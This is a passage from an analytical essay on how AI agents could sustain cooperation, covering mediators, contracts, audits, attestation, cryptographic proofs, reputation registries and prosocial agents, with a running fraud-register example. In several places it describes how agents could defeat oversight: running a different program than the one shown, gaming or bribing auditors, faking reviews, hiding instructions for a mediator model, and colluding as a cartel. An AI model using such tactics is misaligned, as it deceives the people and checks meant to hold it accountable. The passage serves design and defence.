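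Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs and revise them over ten rounds. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, they relied mainly on how the opponent had behaved, which is closer to an ordinary repeated game. When the researchers simulated selection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

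A principal could also show the others one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can change what its program does without the others noticing, letting players read each other's programs doesn't change which outcomes are possible, at least when players don't choose at random. Nobody would then contribute to the register. The agents would therefore need attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular program ran on particular hardware.

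### Cooperation based on similarity

Agents that can't read each other's code may still know that they tend to make similar decisions. Suppose an agent believes that if it contributes to the register, each of the other nine will too with probability *b*. Contributing costs it 4 credits overall, but it expects to gain 2 × 9 × *b* = 18*b* credits from the others' contributions. It is better off contributing if *b* is above 2/9, the same threshold as for repetition. This reasoning is valid under evidential decision theory, which lets an agent treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the agent's choice doesn't cause theirs.

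*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, using a score from 0% to 100%. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0%, switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Cooperation was much harder with more than two players, so a similarity score might not be enough to get ten agents to cooperate, even though the register's threshold is low.

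The models largely ignored where the score came from. Some scores supposedly measured how closely two models' random die rolls or coin tosses matched, which doesn't predict how either would play. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when these scores were higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly treated these scores as noise, but at a score of 100%, one of them cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two-thirds. A free rider could therefore get some agents to contribute by advertising a high but meaningless score.

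Similarity scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues based the scores on models' answers to moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gains from cooperation. That is slightly above mediation's result in *CoopEval*, but it comes only from the prisoner's dilemma and a different set of models. When the scores were based on answers to a very difficult exam, the answers differed so much that the models almost always defected. But when models judged their similarity themselves, by reading another model's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on that exam.

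### What each mechanism requires

| Mechanism | What it requires | How an agent could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Agents that expect to meet again and can see who contributed | Cheat just before leaving the market |
| Reputation | Identities that are costly to replace, and accurate records | Return under a new name |
| Mediation | A trusted third party that can act for every agent | Stay out, if the others would go ahead anyway |
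| Contracts | Somebody who can recognise a breach and collect the fine | Keep no money that anyone can seize |
| Reading code | Evidence that the program on show is the one running | Show one program and run another |
| Similarity | A score that reflects how the agents really choose | Advertise an inflated score |

Repetition requires the least from outsiders, and agents that trade every day would easily pass the 2/9 threshold. But repetition did poorly in the public goods game before selection, and it offers no protection against an agent that plans to leave. Contracts did best in that game and work even if the agents never meet again, but they depend most on an outside authority.

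Deposits would make fines easier to collect. Each agent could deposit 5 credits with the marketplace when it signs and get them back after contributing, so nobody would have to pursue a principal in another country for the money. The marketplace could also tie each agent to a verified customer, which would make it harder for an agent that broke an agreement to return under a new name. However, the marketplace might not be a neutral judge if it earned commission on fraudulent sales. Sellers' agents could also use the same deposits to enforce a price-fixing agreement.

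### Language models as mediators

The mediators in *CoopEval* followed simple plans that listed one action for each possible number of delegating agents. A language model acting as mediator could handle more complicated conditions, stated in ordinary language. One buying agent might offer to check only complaints written in German, another might rather pay 8 credits than check any, and one that seldom trades might refuse to pay more than 4. The mediator could look for a division of work and money that all ten agents would accept.

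The mediator could run in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to stop even the computer's operator from reading or altering a program's data. The agents could tell the mediator their limits in confidence, and it would announce only the terms it proposed or the fact that it had found none. If the talks failed, no agent would learn which of the others had blocked a deal.

But secure hardware can show only which program ran, not whether it was fair. A language model might favour the agent that argued best, or follow an instruction an agent hid in its message. Confidentiality also doesn't stop agents from understating what the register is worth to them. If the agents could retry after each failure, one could raise its offer gradually until it found the least the others would accept.

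The model would also need some power over the agents to enforce the deal. If it controlled their deposits, it could refund the agents that contributed and pay out the other deposits as fines. But an agent that tricked the model could then take the other members' money as well as win better terms.

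## Checking that the public good was delivered

A mediator or marketplace that holds the agents' deposits has to decide which agents get their money back. If an agent can submit invented names and still collect its deposit, it loses nothing by breaking the agreement.

### From effort to benefit

When an agent says it contributed to the register, it might mean that it did some work, that it published entries, that the entries are correct, or that they saved buyers money. Each claim is harder to check than the one before, and evidence for one doesn't establish the next.

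| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made an effort | A signed log showing that it opened 20 complaints | It opened them and never investigated |
| It delivered an output | A batch of names, published on time in the agreed format | It made the names up |
| The output works | Somebody repeats a sample of the checks and gets the same results | The sellers have already changed their names |
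| Others benefited | Buyers who use the register lose less to fraud than buyers who don't | The fraudulent sellers may have switched to the buyers without it |

The log is the weakest evidence because an agent can write a false log and sign it. The digital signature shows only who wrote the log and that nobody has altered it since.

The coalition cares most about the benefit, but one agent's contribution to it is very hard to measure. Suppose a full register of ten batches saves each agent 20 credits a week, while an agent's weekly losses typically vary by about 20 credits for unrelated reasons. The coalition could hide the entries from five agents chosen at random and compare the two groups' losses. After four weeks, the expected difference would be about three times the standard error, which is strong evidence that the register works. A single batch saves each reader only 2 credits a week,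 so the same test of one agent's entries would need about 160 weeks, or three years, to reach two standard errors. To set individual payments, the agents would therefore have to check the entries directly.

### Auditing one job in five

Suppose each agent pays a deposit before it checks a batch, and loses the deposit if an audit finds the batch worthless. Skipping the work saves 6 credits. If an auditor re-checks one job in five, chosen at random, and always catches an agent that skipped the work, a deposit of 30 credits makes the expected loss equal to the 6 credits saved, and any larger deposit deters cheating. A member that skips the work also loses the 2 credits that its own entries would have saved it, so the threshold for members is 20 credits. The threshold of 30 also covers hired checkers, which never use the register.

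Now suppose that audits wrongly fail 5% of honest work. An honest agent then loses its deposit in 1% of jobs, which makes honesty slightly less attractive. The deposit *D* now has to satisfy 0.2*D* = 6 + 0.01*D*. It rises to about 31.6 credits, and honest agents lose about 0.3 credits per job on average.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of an audit, *d* the chance that an audit catches skipped work and *f* the chance that it fails honest work. Then:

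Deposit = 6 / (*p* × (*d* − *f*))

Honest agent's expected loss per job = 6*f* / (*d* − *f*)

| Jobs audited | Skipped work caught | Honest work failed | Deposit | Honest loss per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 0% | 30 | 0 |
| 1 in 5 | 100% | 5% | 31.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 20 | 100% | 5% | 126.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 5 | 81% | 39% | 71.4 | 5.6 |

The chance of an audit doesn't appear in the second formula, so auditing less often saves money and costs honest agents no more on average. But it requires a larger deposit, which agents with little cash may be unable to pay. The auditor's accuracy matters much more than how often it audits. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rates of Loki, an automatic fact-checker, on AI-written answers, and the last row uses those rates. With an auditor that unreliable, an honest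 agent would lose almost as much in deposits as it spent on the work.

### What secure hardware proves

Attestation can replace some of this re-checking. When a trusted execution environment loads a program, it computes a hash of the code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The environment then signs a document containing this fingerprint and a hash of the program's input and output. Anyone with the public code can compute the expected fingerprint and check the signature.

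Jin and colleagues used Amazon's version to prove that an agent's answers had passed through a guardrail, a program that screens them for harmful content or errors. They simulated 210 attacks in which a developer altered the guardrail, the signed document or the answer, and the checks caught every one. Answers took about a third longer, and the computer cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, which is still affordable for a register.

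However, one of the guardrails caught only 54% of unsafe content, and a developer can study a public guardrail to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety. Similarly, an attestation for the register could show that an agent ran the agreed fraud-checking program on a complaint and that the program returned "fraudulent". It couldn't show whether the complaint was genuine or written by a rival seller.

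*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that when an agent's code is private, attestation can show that a particular program ran, but not that the program deserves trust. An auditor could inspect the code confidentially and publish a verdict with the code's fingerprint. That verdict would then apply to every later attestation of the same code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes attestation for AI systems that assess grant applications. The strength of the evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date record of the approved software and trust in the chipmaker.

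Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap attack that defeats the latest enclave protections from all three main chipmakers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a principal has if its agent runs on the principal's own computer. The coalition would therefore do better to accept attestations only from machines the principal doesn't control, such as a cloud company's.

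### Proofs of computation

Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chipmaker. The agent's operator first publishes a commitment to the model, which works like a fingerprint and stops the operator from changing the model later. With each answer, the operator provides a proof that this model computed it from the given input. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the private data. The proof system turns the computation into a long list of equations and tests them with random challenges that a false answer will almost certainly fail.

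*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a proof takes from milliseconds to seconds, but producing one has been slow. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments. The paper also lists a newer system, from the company Attestable, that proves 53 tokens a second on a single data-centre chip for Gemma 4 31B, a model more than twice as large. At that rate, proving a 500-token verdict on a complaint would take less than ten seconds. That would be fast enough for the ten agents to use, but the proof would still be valid if the model wrongly accused an honest seller.

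Verification takes less computation if the verifier checks only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier then picks a random path from the output back to the input and recomputes the values along it. Checking scattered points instead would miss many model substitutions, because a substitute's values tend to diverge from the original's only in the later layers. The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

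This method offers weaker assurance than a full proof because it mainly detects operators that use a substantially different model. It also reveals some of the model's internal values. Anchuri and colleagues consider it suitable where operators face penalties if caught, which is also the reasoning behind auditing one job in five.

They also describe a protocol for two operators that run the same computation and disagree about the result. A judge repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds the first step where the two differ, then recomputes that step. Forty rounds are enough for a trillion steps, if at least one operator is honest.

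Some methods aim only to identify the model. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one called SVIP, which provides evidence that a specific model produced a specific output, something ordinary logs can't show. SVIP would help if an agent promised to use a strong model for the fraud checks but secretly used a cheaper one.

### Registries of identity and reputation

The coalition must be able to identify an agent before it can hold that agent accountable for its record. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries on the Ethereum blockchain. One gives each agent an identity, one collects feedback from its clients and one records independent checks of its work. A check might be a hardware attestation, or a validator might repeat the job after staking money that it can lose for a false report. The proposal lets each validation service decide what validators earn and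 lose, although the audit example shows how much depends on those amounts.

The identity and feedback registries went live in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined their records on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to mid-May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They counted about 173,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The third registry, for independent checks, was not yet in use on any of these blockchains.

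The feedback was worse, with at least 98.7% of it including no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The registry's scoring function takes a plain average and sets almost no limit on the size of a rating, so one extreme rating can produce any score. An agent with nine ratings that average 95 would drop to zero after one rating of −855. Even if ratings had to lie between 0 and 100, one false top rating would lift the median agent's score above 90. Posting that rating on Base costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent had received 70 cents in payments.

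Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing which accounts had received their first money from the same source. This flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. A shared source suggests common control but doesn't prove it. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base would have no feedback left.

The researchers recommend using a median instead of an average, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each principal rather than each account. The limit on principals matters most, because an operator with two accounts can pay itself and then review that real transaction.

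Even accurate scores wouldn't limit how much a buyer can lose by relying on them. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes basing payment limits on how much honest agents are willing to risk on one another. If honest agents will risk a total of 30 credits on an operator and everyone it vouches for, the operator can't take more than 30 credits, however many names it uses.

### How agents could defeat the checks

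Agents may tailor their work to whatever the audit measures. If auditors count names, an agent can copy well-known fraudsters from old news reports. If auditors test whether the published names are correct, it can publish the two obvious cases in a batch and ignore eight that need investigation. Its entries would pass every audit but save buyers very little.

The coalition could test agents by mixing in complaints whose answers it already knows. Suppose three of the 20 complaints in a batch are about known fraudsters, and the agent can't tell which. An agent that investigated only ten complaints and ignored the rest would miss at least one of the three about 89% of the time. These tests take little work to mark, but the coalition would have to keep writing new ones, since agents could share the old ones.

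Bribery is harder to prevent. An agent that has skipped the work and learns that it faces an audit would pay up to its whole deposit to pass. If the auditor accepts 10 credits, cheating costs an average of 2 credits in bribes and saves 6. Cheating remains profitable as long as the bribe is below 30 credits, and increasing the agent's deposit doesn't help if the auditor still accepts the same bribe. The auditor could pay a deposit too, but if somebody re-checks one audit in ten, that deposit would have to be at least 300 credits to make the auditor refuse bribes of less than 30.

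Drawing the auditor by lottery after the work is finished and keeping its name secret would make bribes harder to arrange. Agents would also need a way to appeal, because a dishonest auditor could threaten to fail an agent's good work unless that agent paid.

Choosing auditors by lottery assumes that they are independent. If half the names in the draw secretly belong to the cheating agent's principal, only half of the agent's audits are independent, and the deposit has to double to 60. If nine in ten do, the deposit has to be 300. An operator that registers under many names therefore weakens audits as well as quadratic funding, and an open registry full of unverified accounts would be a poor place to recruit auditors.

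### Paying for the audits

Honest checking is also a public good. If re-checking a batch costs 6 credits, re-checking one in five of the ten batches costs an average of 12 credits per round.

Suppose every agent would skip the work if there were no audits. Each agent then gains 14 credits from having audits, ignoring the small losses from mistaken ones. If an agent knew that nobody else would pay, it would cover the full 12-credit cost itself and still gain 2 credits. But if all ten agents decide separately whether to pay the full cost, there is only about a 16% chance that at least one of them pays in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

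The simplest remedy is to add 1.2 credits to each agent's contribution when it joins, which lowers its net gain from 14 credits to 12.8. Forfeited deposits could cover part of the cost, since mistaken audits alone would bring in about 3 credits per round. But an auditor paid from forfeited deposits would have a reason to fail honest agents.

### Paying after the fact

With retroactive funding, a sponsor waits to see which projects helped, then pays for those. Suppose the marketplace promises 20 credits next year for each batch that proves useful. A checker that estimates a 40% chance of earning this expects 8 credits for work that costs it 6. However, it has to do the work now and wait a year for the money.

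An impact certificate solves that problem by letting the checker sell its claim to the future payment. If an investor buys the certificate for 7 credits, the checker gains 1 credit for certain, and the investor expects to gain 1 credit for taking the risk. In 2015, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried, on a small scale, buying certificates for completed projects.

Optimism, a blockchain network built on top of Ethereum, has run much larger rounds of retroactive funding. In its third round, which finished in January 2024, appointed voters divided 30 million of the network's tokens among 501 projects. More than 600 had applied. Critics objected that no voter could assess so many properly, and that this favoured projects voters already knew.

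In the fourth round, later that year, the voters instead chose which measures of impact to use, such as numbers of users and transactions. A formula then divided 10 million tokens among about 200 projects. This spared voters from assessing every project but gave projects a reason to inflate their numbers. Some measures therefore counted only users who seemed to be real people.

The same dispute would arise over the register. Even with a year of data, nobody could tell what one batch achieved, so the marketplace would have to rely on somebody's judgement. Buyers would mostly care about the fraud they avoided, while honest sellers would care about false accusations. Both might distrust the marketplace as a judge because it earns commission on fraudulent sales.

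Retroactive funding can also reward reckless projects, because a failed project normally earns nothing but doesn't pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a checker publishes every name that appears in any complaint. This is equally likely to save buyers 40 credits or to cost honest sellers 60, so on average it does 10 credits of harm. If the marketplace pays 40 credits for the good result and nothing for the bad one, the checker still expects to receive 20. A deposit of 60 credits, payable to wrongly accused sellers, would turn that expected gain into a loss of 10.

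### Work under way

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, is spending nearly £50 million on a programme to build tools that would let AI agents coordinate securely. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), includes verifiable reporting among its aims, meaning that an agent could turn the record of what it did into a short statement that its user can check. It recommends secure hardware for low-stakes dealings and cryptography for high-stakes ones that can tolerate the overhead. Faster proof systems should make cryptography practical for more dealings.

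ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) lists grants of £100,000 to £3 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes research on "self-proving" models, which learn to produce a checkable proof along with each answer. A proof that an answer is correct would be more useful to the register than a proof that a particular model produced it. But whether a seller sent a parcel is a fact about the world, so the model would still need reliable delivery records.

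Marro's exploratory project for the programme, *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, reports that two agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a contract and write it as a self-enforcing smart contract. The team wants to extend this to groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents. Automatic enforcement would stop an agent from withholding a fine, but an auditor would still have to report whether the fraud checks were genuine.

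ARIA also plans a public test, the Scaling Trust Arena, in which agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade and sell real products. ARIA had aimed to open the arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while others will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. The arena could show how well agreements hold when opponents have a reason to fake the evidence, which the agents in *CoopEval* had no way to do.

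## What contracts cannot cover

Audits and automatic fines can hold an agent to the terms of its contract, but the terms may leave something out. The register's contract might require every agent to check 20 complaints a week but not cover a week when one gang opens 500 fake shops. Economists call a contract incomplete if it can't distinguish all the circumstances that matter to the parties.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that selfish agents will lose something to such gaps under any realistic set of rules. They propose building prosocial agents, which give weight to others' gains as well as their own.

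### Two firms and one software project

In the main example, two firms' AI agents build software together. An agent can stay out and use what the other builds, take part with little effort, or work hard. The firms can easily check whether an agent took part, so a contract can require it. But neither firm can prove how hard the other's agent worked.

The table shows one agent's payoff in credits when both take part. The figures follow the formula that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments.

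| | Partner works hard | Partner slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works hard | 16 | 13 |
| Agent slacks | 18 | 12 |

With no contract, both agents would stay out and get 4 credits each, so a contract that requires participation helps a lot. But an agent whose partner works hard can gain 2 credits by slacking, and the partner then loses 3. A fine for staying out doesn't deter this, because an agent that slacks has still taken part.

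The remaining loss can be small. An agent whose partner slacks does better by working hard, so in one equilibrium, one agent works hard and the other slacks. Together they get 31 credits, only 1 less than if both worked hard. Identical agents that can't agree on who will slack do worse. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each works hard a third of the time, and together they average 28 credits.

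The firms could also tie payments to the result. Suppose the client accepts the software 90% of the time if both agents work hard and 70% of the time if one slacks. If each firm has to pay an outsider more than 10 credits whenever the client rejects the software, neither firm gains from its agent slacking. The fines must go to an outsider because fines the firms paid each other would cancel out. But if slacking lowered the chance of acceptance by only 1 percentage point, the fine would have to exceed 200 credits, over 12 times what each firm earns from the project.

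### From missing clauses to lost welfare

The general argument has five steps:

1. A contract sorts circumstances into classes and applies the same rule throughout each class.
2. In some classes, no single joint action is best in every circumstance.
3. Whatever contract the parties write, there are some circumstances in which the best joint action is not a Nash equilibrium.
4. Selfish agents therefore miss the best action in those circumstances, so they lose some welfare on average under every such contract.
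5. Agents that give enough weight to the group's total would choose the best action.

Step 3 assumes what Huang and colleagues call strict incontractibility. Most of the argument depends on this assumption, and anyone who accepts it has almost accepted the conclusion, because step 4 follows in a few lines.

Step 2 alone wouldn't be enough. Suppose some complaints call for a phone call and others for a search of account records, but the register's contract requires only an investigation. If both methods take the same effort, a selfish agent has no reason to pick the wrong one, so the contract's failure to distinguish them does no harm.

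The paper proves that step 3 holds in two kinds of social dilemma. In one, cheating leaves the same evidence as cooperating, so every fine or reward applies equally to both. In the other, the contract can't impose a payment large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. According to the paper, the result fails if contracts can cover everything or if payments for the right outcome have no upper limit, but both cases are unrealistic. A limit is plausible because a firm may not have enough to pay the 200-credit fine.

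The loss that the theorem guarantees can be very small. Its lower bound is the probability of the rarest circumstance multiplied by the smallest loss from missing the best action. If those are 1% and 1 credit, the guaranteed loss is 0.01 credits. The May 2026 abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* ruled out any "realistic" mechanism that eliminates the loss, but the later abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, makes the more cautious claim that no "common" mechanism does.

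An older objection comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties don't need to describe every circumstance in advance if they can forecast their possible payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, because a contract based on payoffs can do as well. Critics doubted that people could meet these conditions. AI agents might find the commitment easier, since they could put the contract in code that nobody can change, but such code still wouldn't help with effort that a partner never observes.

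Step 5 doesn't require full altruism. In the software project, an agent would work hard if it valued its partner's credits at least two-thirds as much as its own, since slacking gains it 2 credits and costs the partner 3. For the register, valuing the others' credits two-ninths as much as its own is enough, because contributing costs an agent 4 credits and brings the other nine 18 in total. However, even agents with good intentions have to know which action is best.

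### Testing contracts with hidden effort

To test the theory, Huang and colleagues wrote 30 stories for each of two games and had five models play each story five times. In one story, two competing AI companies decide whether to enforce safeguards against fraud and whether to put high or low effort into that choice. In some runs, the two agents first negotiated an agreement. A separate model could then turn the agreement into code that fined an agent, moved points between agents or overrode a choice, but the code had no information about effort.

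Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, others had instructions to maximise the group's total, and the rest had neither. The table gives the efficiency they reached in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged over the five models.

| | Selfish | Neither instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced code contract | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Unenforced agreement | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100.0% |
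| No contract | 0.0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |

"Efficiency" here means the share of games that ended in the best joint outcome. If one agent in the software project slacked, the pair would score zero on efficiency even though it earned 31 of the possible 32 credits. Measured by payoffs, selfish agents with code contracts got 63% of what prosocial agents got without contracts, which is still a large loss. Hidden effort didn't cause all of that loss, because the contracts secured basic cooperation only 82% of the time. Selfish agents' efficiency also ranged from 0.7% for GPT-4o to 60.7% for Gemma 4 31B, so skill at writing and using contracts mattered too.

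A simpler version of the game, without hidden effort, supports the theory better. The gap between selfish and prosocial agents under code contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. In both versions, the best action was always for both agents to cooperate, with high effort where effort was a choice. The experiment therefore tests hidden effort but not the claim in step 2 about circumstances that a contract can't tell apart.

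The middle column casts doubt on the conclusion that agents must be prosocial. Agents with neither instruction did about as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one, and far better than with none. They usually worked hard even though the negotiation rules barred them from mentioning effort. This may be because at least one prompt told them to honour their commitment. If so, an instruction to keep agreements in good faith might achieve most of the benefit of an instruction to maximise the total, and principals might accept it more readily.

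Belief in enforcement also matters. A separate test with Grok 4.1 Fast used the same agreement throughout and varied only whether the agents were told that somebody would enforce it. They broke it 4.0% of the time when they expected enforcement and 27.3% when they didn't.

### How much models care by default

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gives to others' payoffs by default, using the games without hidden effort, contracts or instructions about whose payoff to pursue. They assumed that an agent tends to pick the option it values more, with some random errors, and expects its partner to do the same. They then found the weight and error rate that best explain each model's choices.

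GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Grok 4.1 Fast valued a partner's points at between 0% and about 10% of their own. GPT-4o, the only one of the five that doesn't reason before answering, valued them at about 80% or more of its own. By these estimates, only GPT-4o would work hard in the software project or contribute to the register.

But a model's estimated weight poorly predicted how it behaved after an agreement. Gemma's estimated weight was zero, yet with an unenforced agreement and neither instruction, it reached the best outcome in every prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The estimates describe how models treat a stranger in a single game without any discussion, and a coalition would not normally work that way.

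### Contracts for a shared lake

The other experiment uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, the lake refills every month. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, avoided collapse for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across this game and similar ones about grazing and pollution.

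Huang and colleagues added contracts and varied how many of the five agents were prosocial. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons (the maximum possible was 600) and made the lake last about four months longer on average. Unenforced agreements added about 32 tons when the fish reliably doubled. Enforced code contracts reduced the catch by about 28 tons compared with no contract.

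The code contracts did badly because the agents wrote over-cautious limits and rarely changed them. When a contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. Even prosocial agents made this mistake. In one set of five runs with unpredictable growth, every group of these GPT-4o agents kept the fish stock from collapsing, but three groups caught only about 1 ton per agent. From a full lake, each agent could have caught more than 6 tons a month without reducing the stock, even at the lower growth rate.

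These failures are weak evidence about incomplete contracts. When the fish reliably double, one sentence limiting everyone to 10 tons a month is enough. The agents could have written that sentence, so better drafting would fix the problem without making any of them prosocial.

In another version of the lake, agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports that when fish were plentiful, this lawmaking raised the share of groups that survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75.0%, although the difference could be chance once the study's six comparisons are taken into account. When the lake couldn't feed all five agents, only 2.5% of groups survived without anyone starving. The agents often proposed laws that would remove a member, then voted them down.

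Rehm also replayed one such law with different previews. Agents approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and on 55% when the removal would come later. Contracts may be easier to complete early, before anyone knows whom a harsh clause will affect. A shared reserve of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5%, mostly without removing anyone. A coalition could keep a similar reserve for emergencies that its contract doesn't mention.

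### Do agents have to be prosocial?

The prosocial agents in the lake experiment did well partly because their prompt described each agent's reward as the group's total catch. If an agent caught 10 fish and the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. All five agents therefore had the same goal, which removed the dilemma. Ten principals with separate budgets would have to agree to give their agents this instruction.

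Huang and colleagues prove that in strict dilemmas, everyone does better when all agents cooperate than when all defect. This gives principals a reason to want every agent to be prosocial, but not to be the only one deploying a prosocial agent. In the software project, a prosocial agent that works hard for a selfish partner gets 13 credits, while the partner gets 18.

According to the paper, one selfish agent can cause a collapse. If four agents each catch 10 tons from a full lake and the fifth catches 56, only 4 tons remain and fishing ends permanently. When Piatti and colleagues added a selfish newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch nearly halved. The register is less vulnerable to this, since a single free rider costs each of the other nine only 2 credits.

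But free riders can spread. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy the settings of users whose agents earned more. In groups of 64, most users ended up with selfish agents, and the groups did poorly. Tewolde similarly objects to relying on prosocial instructions, because nobody can ensure that every agent in an open market gets them or keeps them under pressure to earn more.

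Selfish agents can also manage without prosociality when they can see what they receive. In Ng and Shen (2026), *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, 18 selfish agents traded goods for 200 rounds while the researchers gradually added 16 programmed cheats. Honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with a mediator that could carry out trades, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk. With contracts they earned 1,130, partly because agents found contracts so cumbersome that they traded much less. Each figure comes from a single run, and the market involved no effort that other agents couldn't see.

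Maximising the group's total can also hurt the agent's own principal. Suppose checking a batch for the register costs one slow agent 15 credits. The batch is still worth 20 credits to the group, so a fully prosocial agent would check it, even though its principal would lose 13. This conflict never arose in the games that Huang and colleagues used, because the best total was also the fairest outcome. Agents can also restrain themselves too much. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) reports that altruistic agents in a similar simulation sometimes took so little that they starved.

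### Certifying prosocial agents

Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could check whether potential partners are prosocial before working with them, perhaps by reading each other's code. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes certificates for prosocial properties. If agents preferred certified partners, developers would have a commercial reason to build agents that qualify, and a prosocial agent would be less likely to end up with a selfish partner.

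An agent's instruction is the easiest thing to certify. Attestation could show that the agent is running a known model with a prompt to maximise the group's total. But the agent also reads other text while it works, and small changes in wording can have large effects. In Rehm's experiment, one added sentence could raise agents' willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A private message from the principal might undo a certified prompt as easily.

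A certifier could instead test how the agent behaves. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, explain that this is difficult because an agent that gives up credits to help another may care about the other agent or expect a favour in return. They suggest varying whether the other agent will find out who helped. If the agent helps only when the other will find out, it probably wants a favour in return. They also warn that current models' dispositions change with the framing of a task, so passing in one setting may reveal little about another.

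Small errors in a certification test would matter in large groups. Suppose a fifth of applicants are selfish, and the test catches 90% of them and never fails a prosocial agent. About 2.4% of certified agents would still be selfish, and a group of ten would have a 22% chance of including at least one. The chance would rise if the certificate became valuable enough to attract more selfish applicants. Certificates would also need renewing, because principals can modify their agents after the test.

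Even a sincere prosocial agent would follow instructions that, as Hadfield and Koh noted, can't cover everything. For example, "Maximise the group's total" doesn't specify how to weigh this year's savings against next year's, so two prosocial agents could still disagree about what to do. People fill the gaps in their contracts with shared norms and laws, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, propose building AI that can do the same.

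Better monitoring is also an alternative to certification. A partner with enough access to verify an agent's values might be able to verify its effort too, and the firms could then make effort a term of the contract. A certificate would still be useful in circumstances the contract doesn't mention, but the certifier probably wouldn't have tested the agent in those either.

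## Who benefits: public goods, club goods and cartels

Agents that care about their whole group can still harm people outside it. The open fraud register helps every buyer, including those whose agents never contribute. If the members kept others from using it, it would help only them, and if they listed honest rivals in it, it would hurt outsiders. Nearly everyone cares at least slightly about some other goods, such as relief from poverty, even if they get nothing from them personally. The same payments and penalties can support all four of these kinds of coalition.

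### From register to blacklist

A club good is something that members can share without using it up and can keep from everyone else. Suppose the ten agents put the batch-by-batch register behind a password. An agent that refuses to contribute now gets nothing instead of 18 credits, while members still net 14 each. Agents therefore do better by contributing, and the members don't need fines to prevent free riding.

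But excluding buyers wastes some of the register's value. Suppose ten small buyers would each save 5 credits by reading the full register. If membership costs 6 credits, none joins, and together they miss 50 credits of savings that the members could have provided at no extra cost. A special price of 4 credits for small buyers would bring them in, but the members would have to be able to tell small buyers from large ones posing as small. The club might also harm outsiders. If fraudulent sellers cheated non-members to recover half of their 200 credits in lost takings, the members would still net 140 credits between them, but outsiders would lose 100.

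Suppose the ten principals also resell some of what they buy, and their agents start listing honest competitors as frauds. A batch of false entries costs 6 credits to prepare and brings each member 2 credits in extra sales, because buyers avoid the accused sellers. Those sellers and their customers lose 40 credits per batch.

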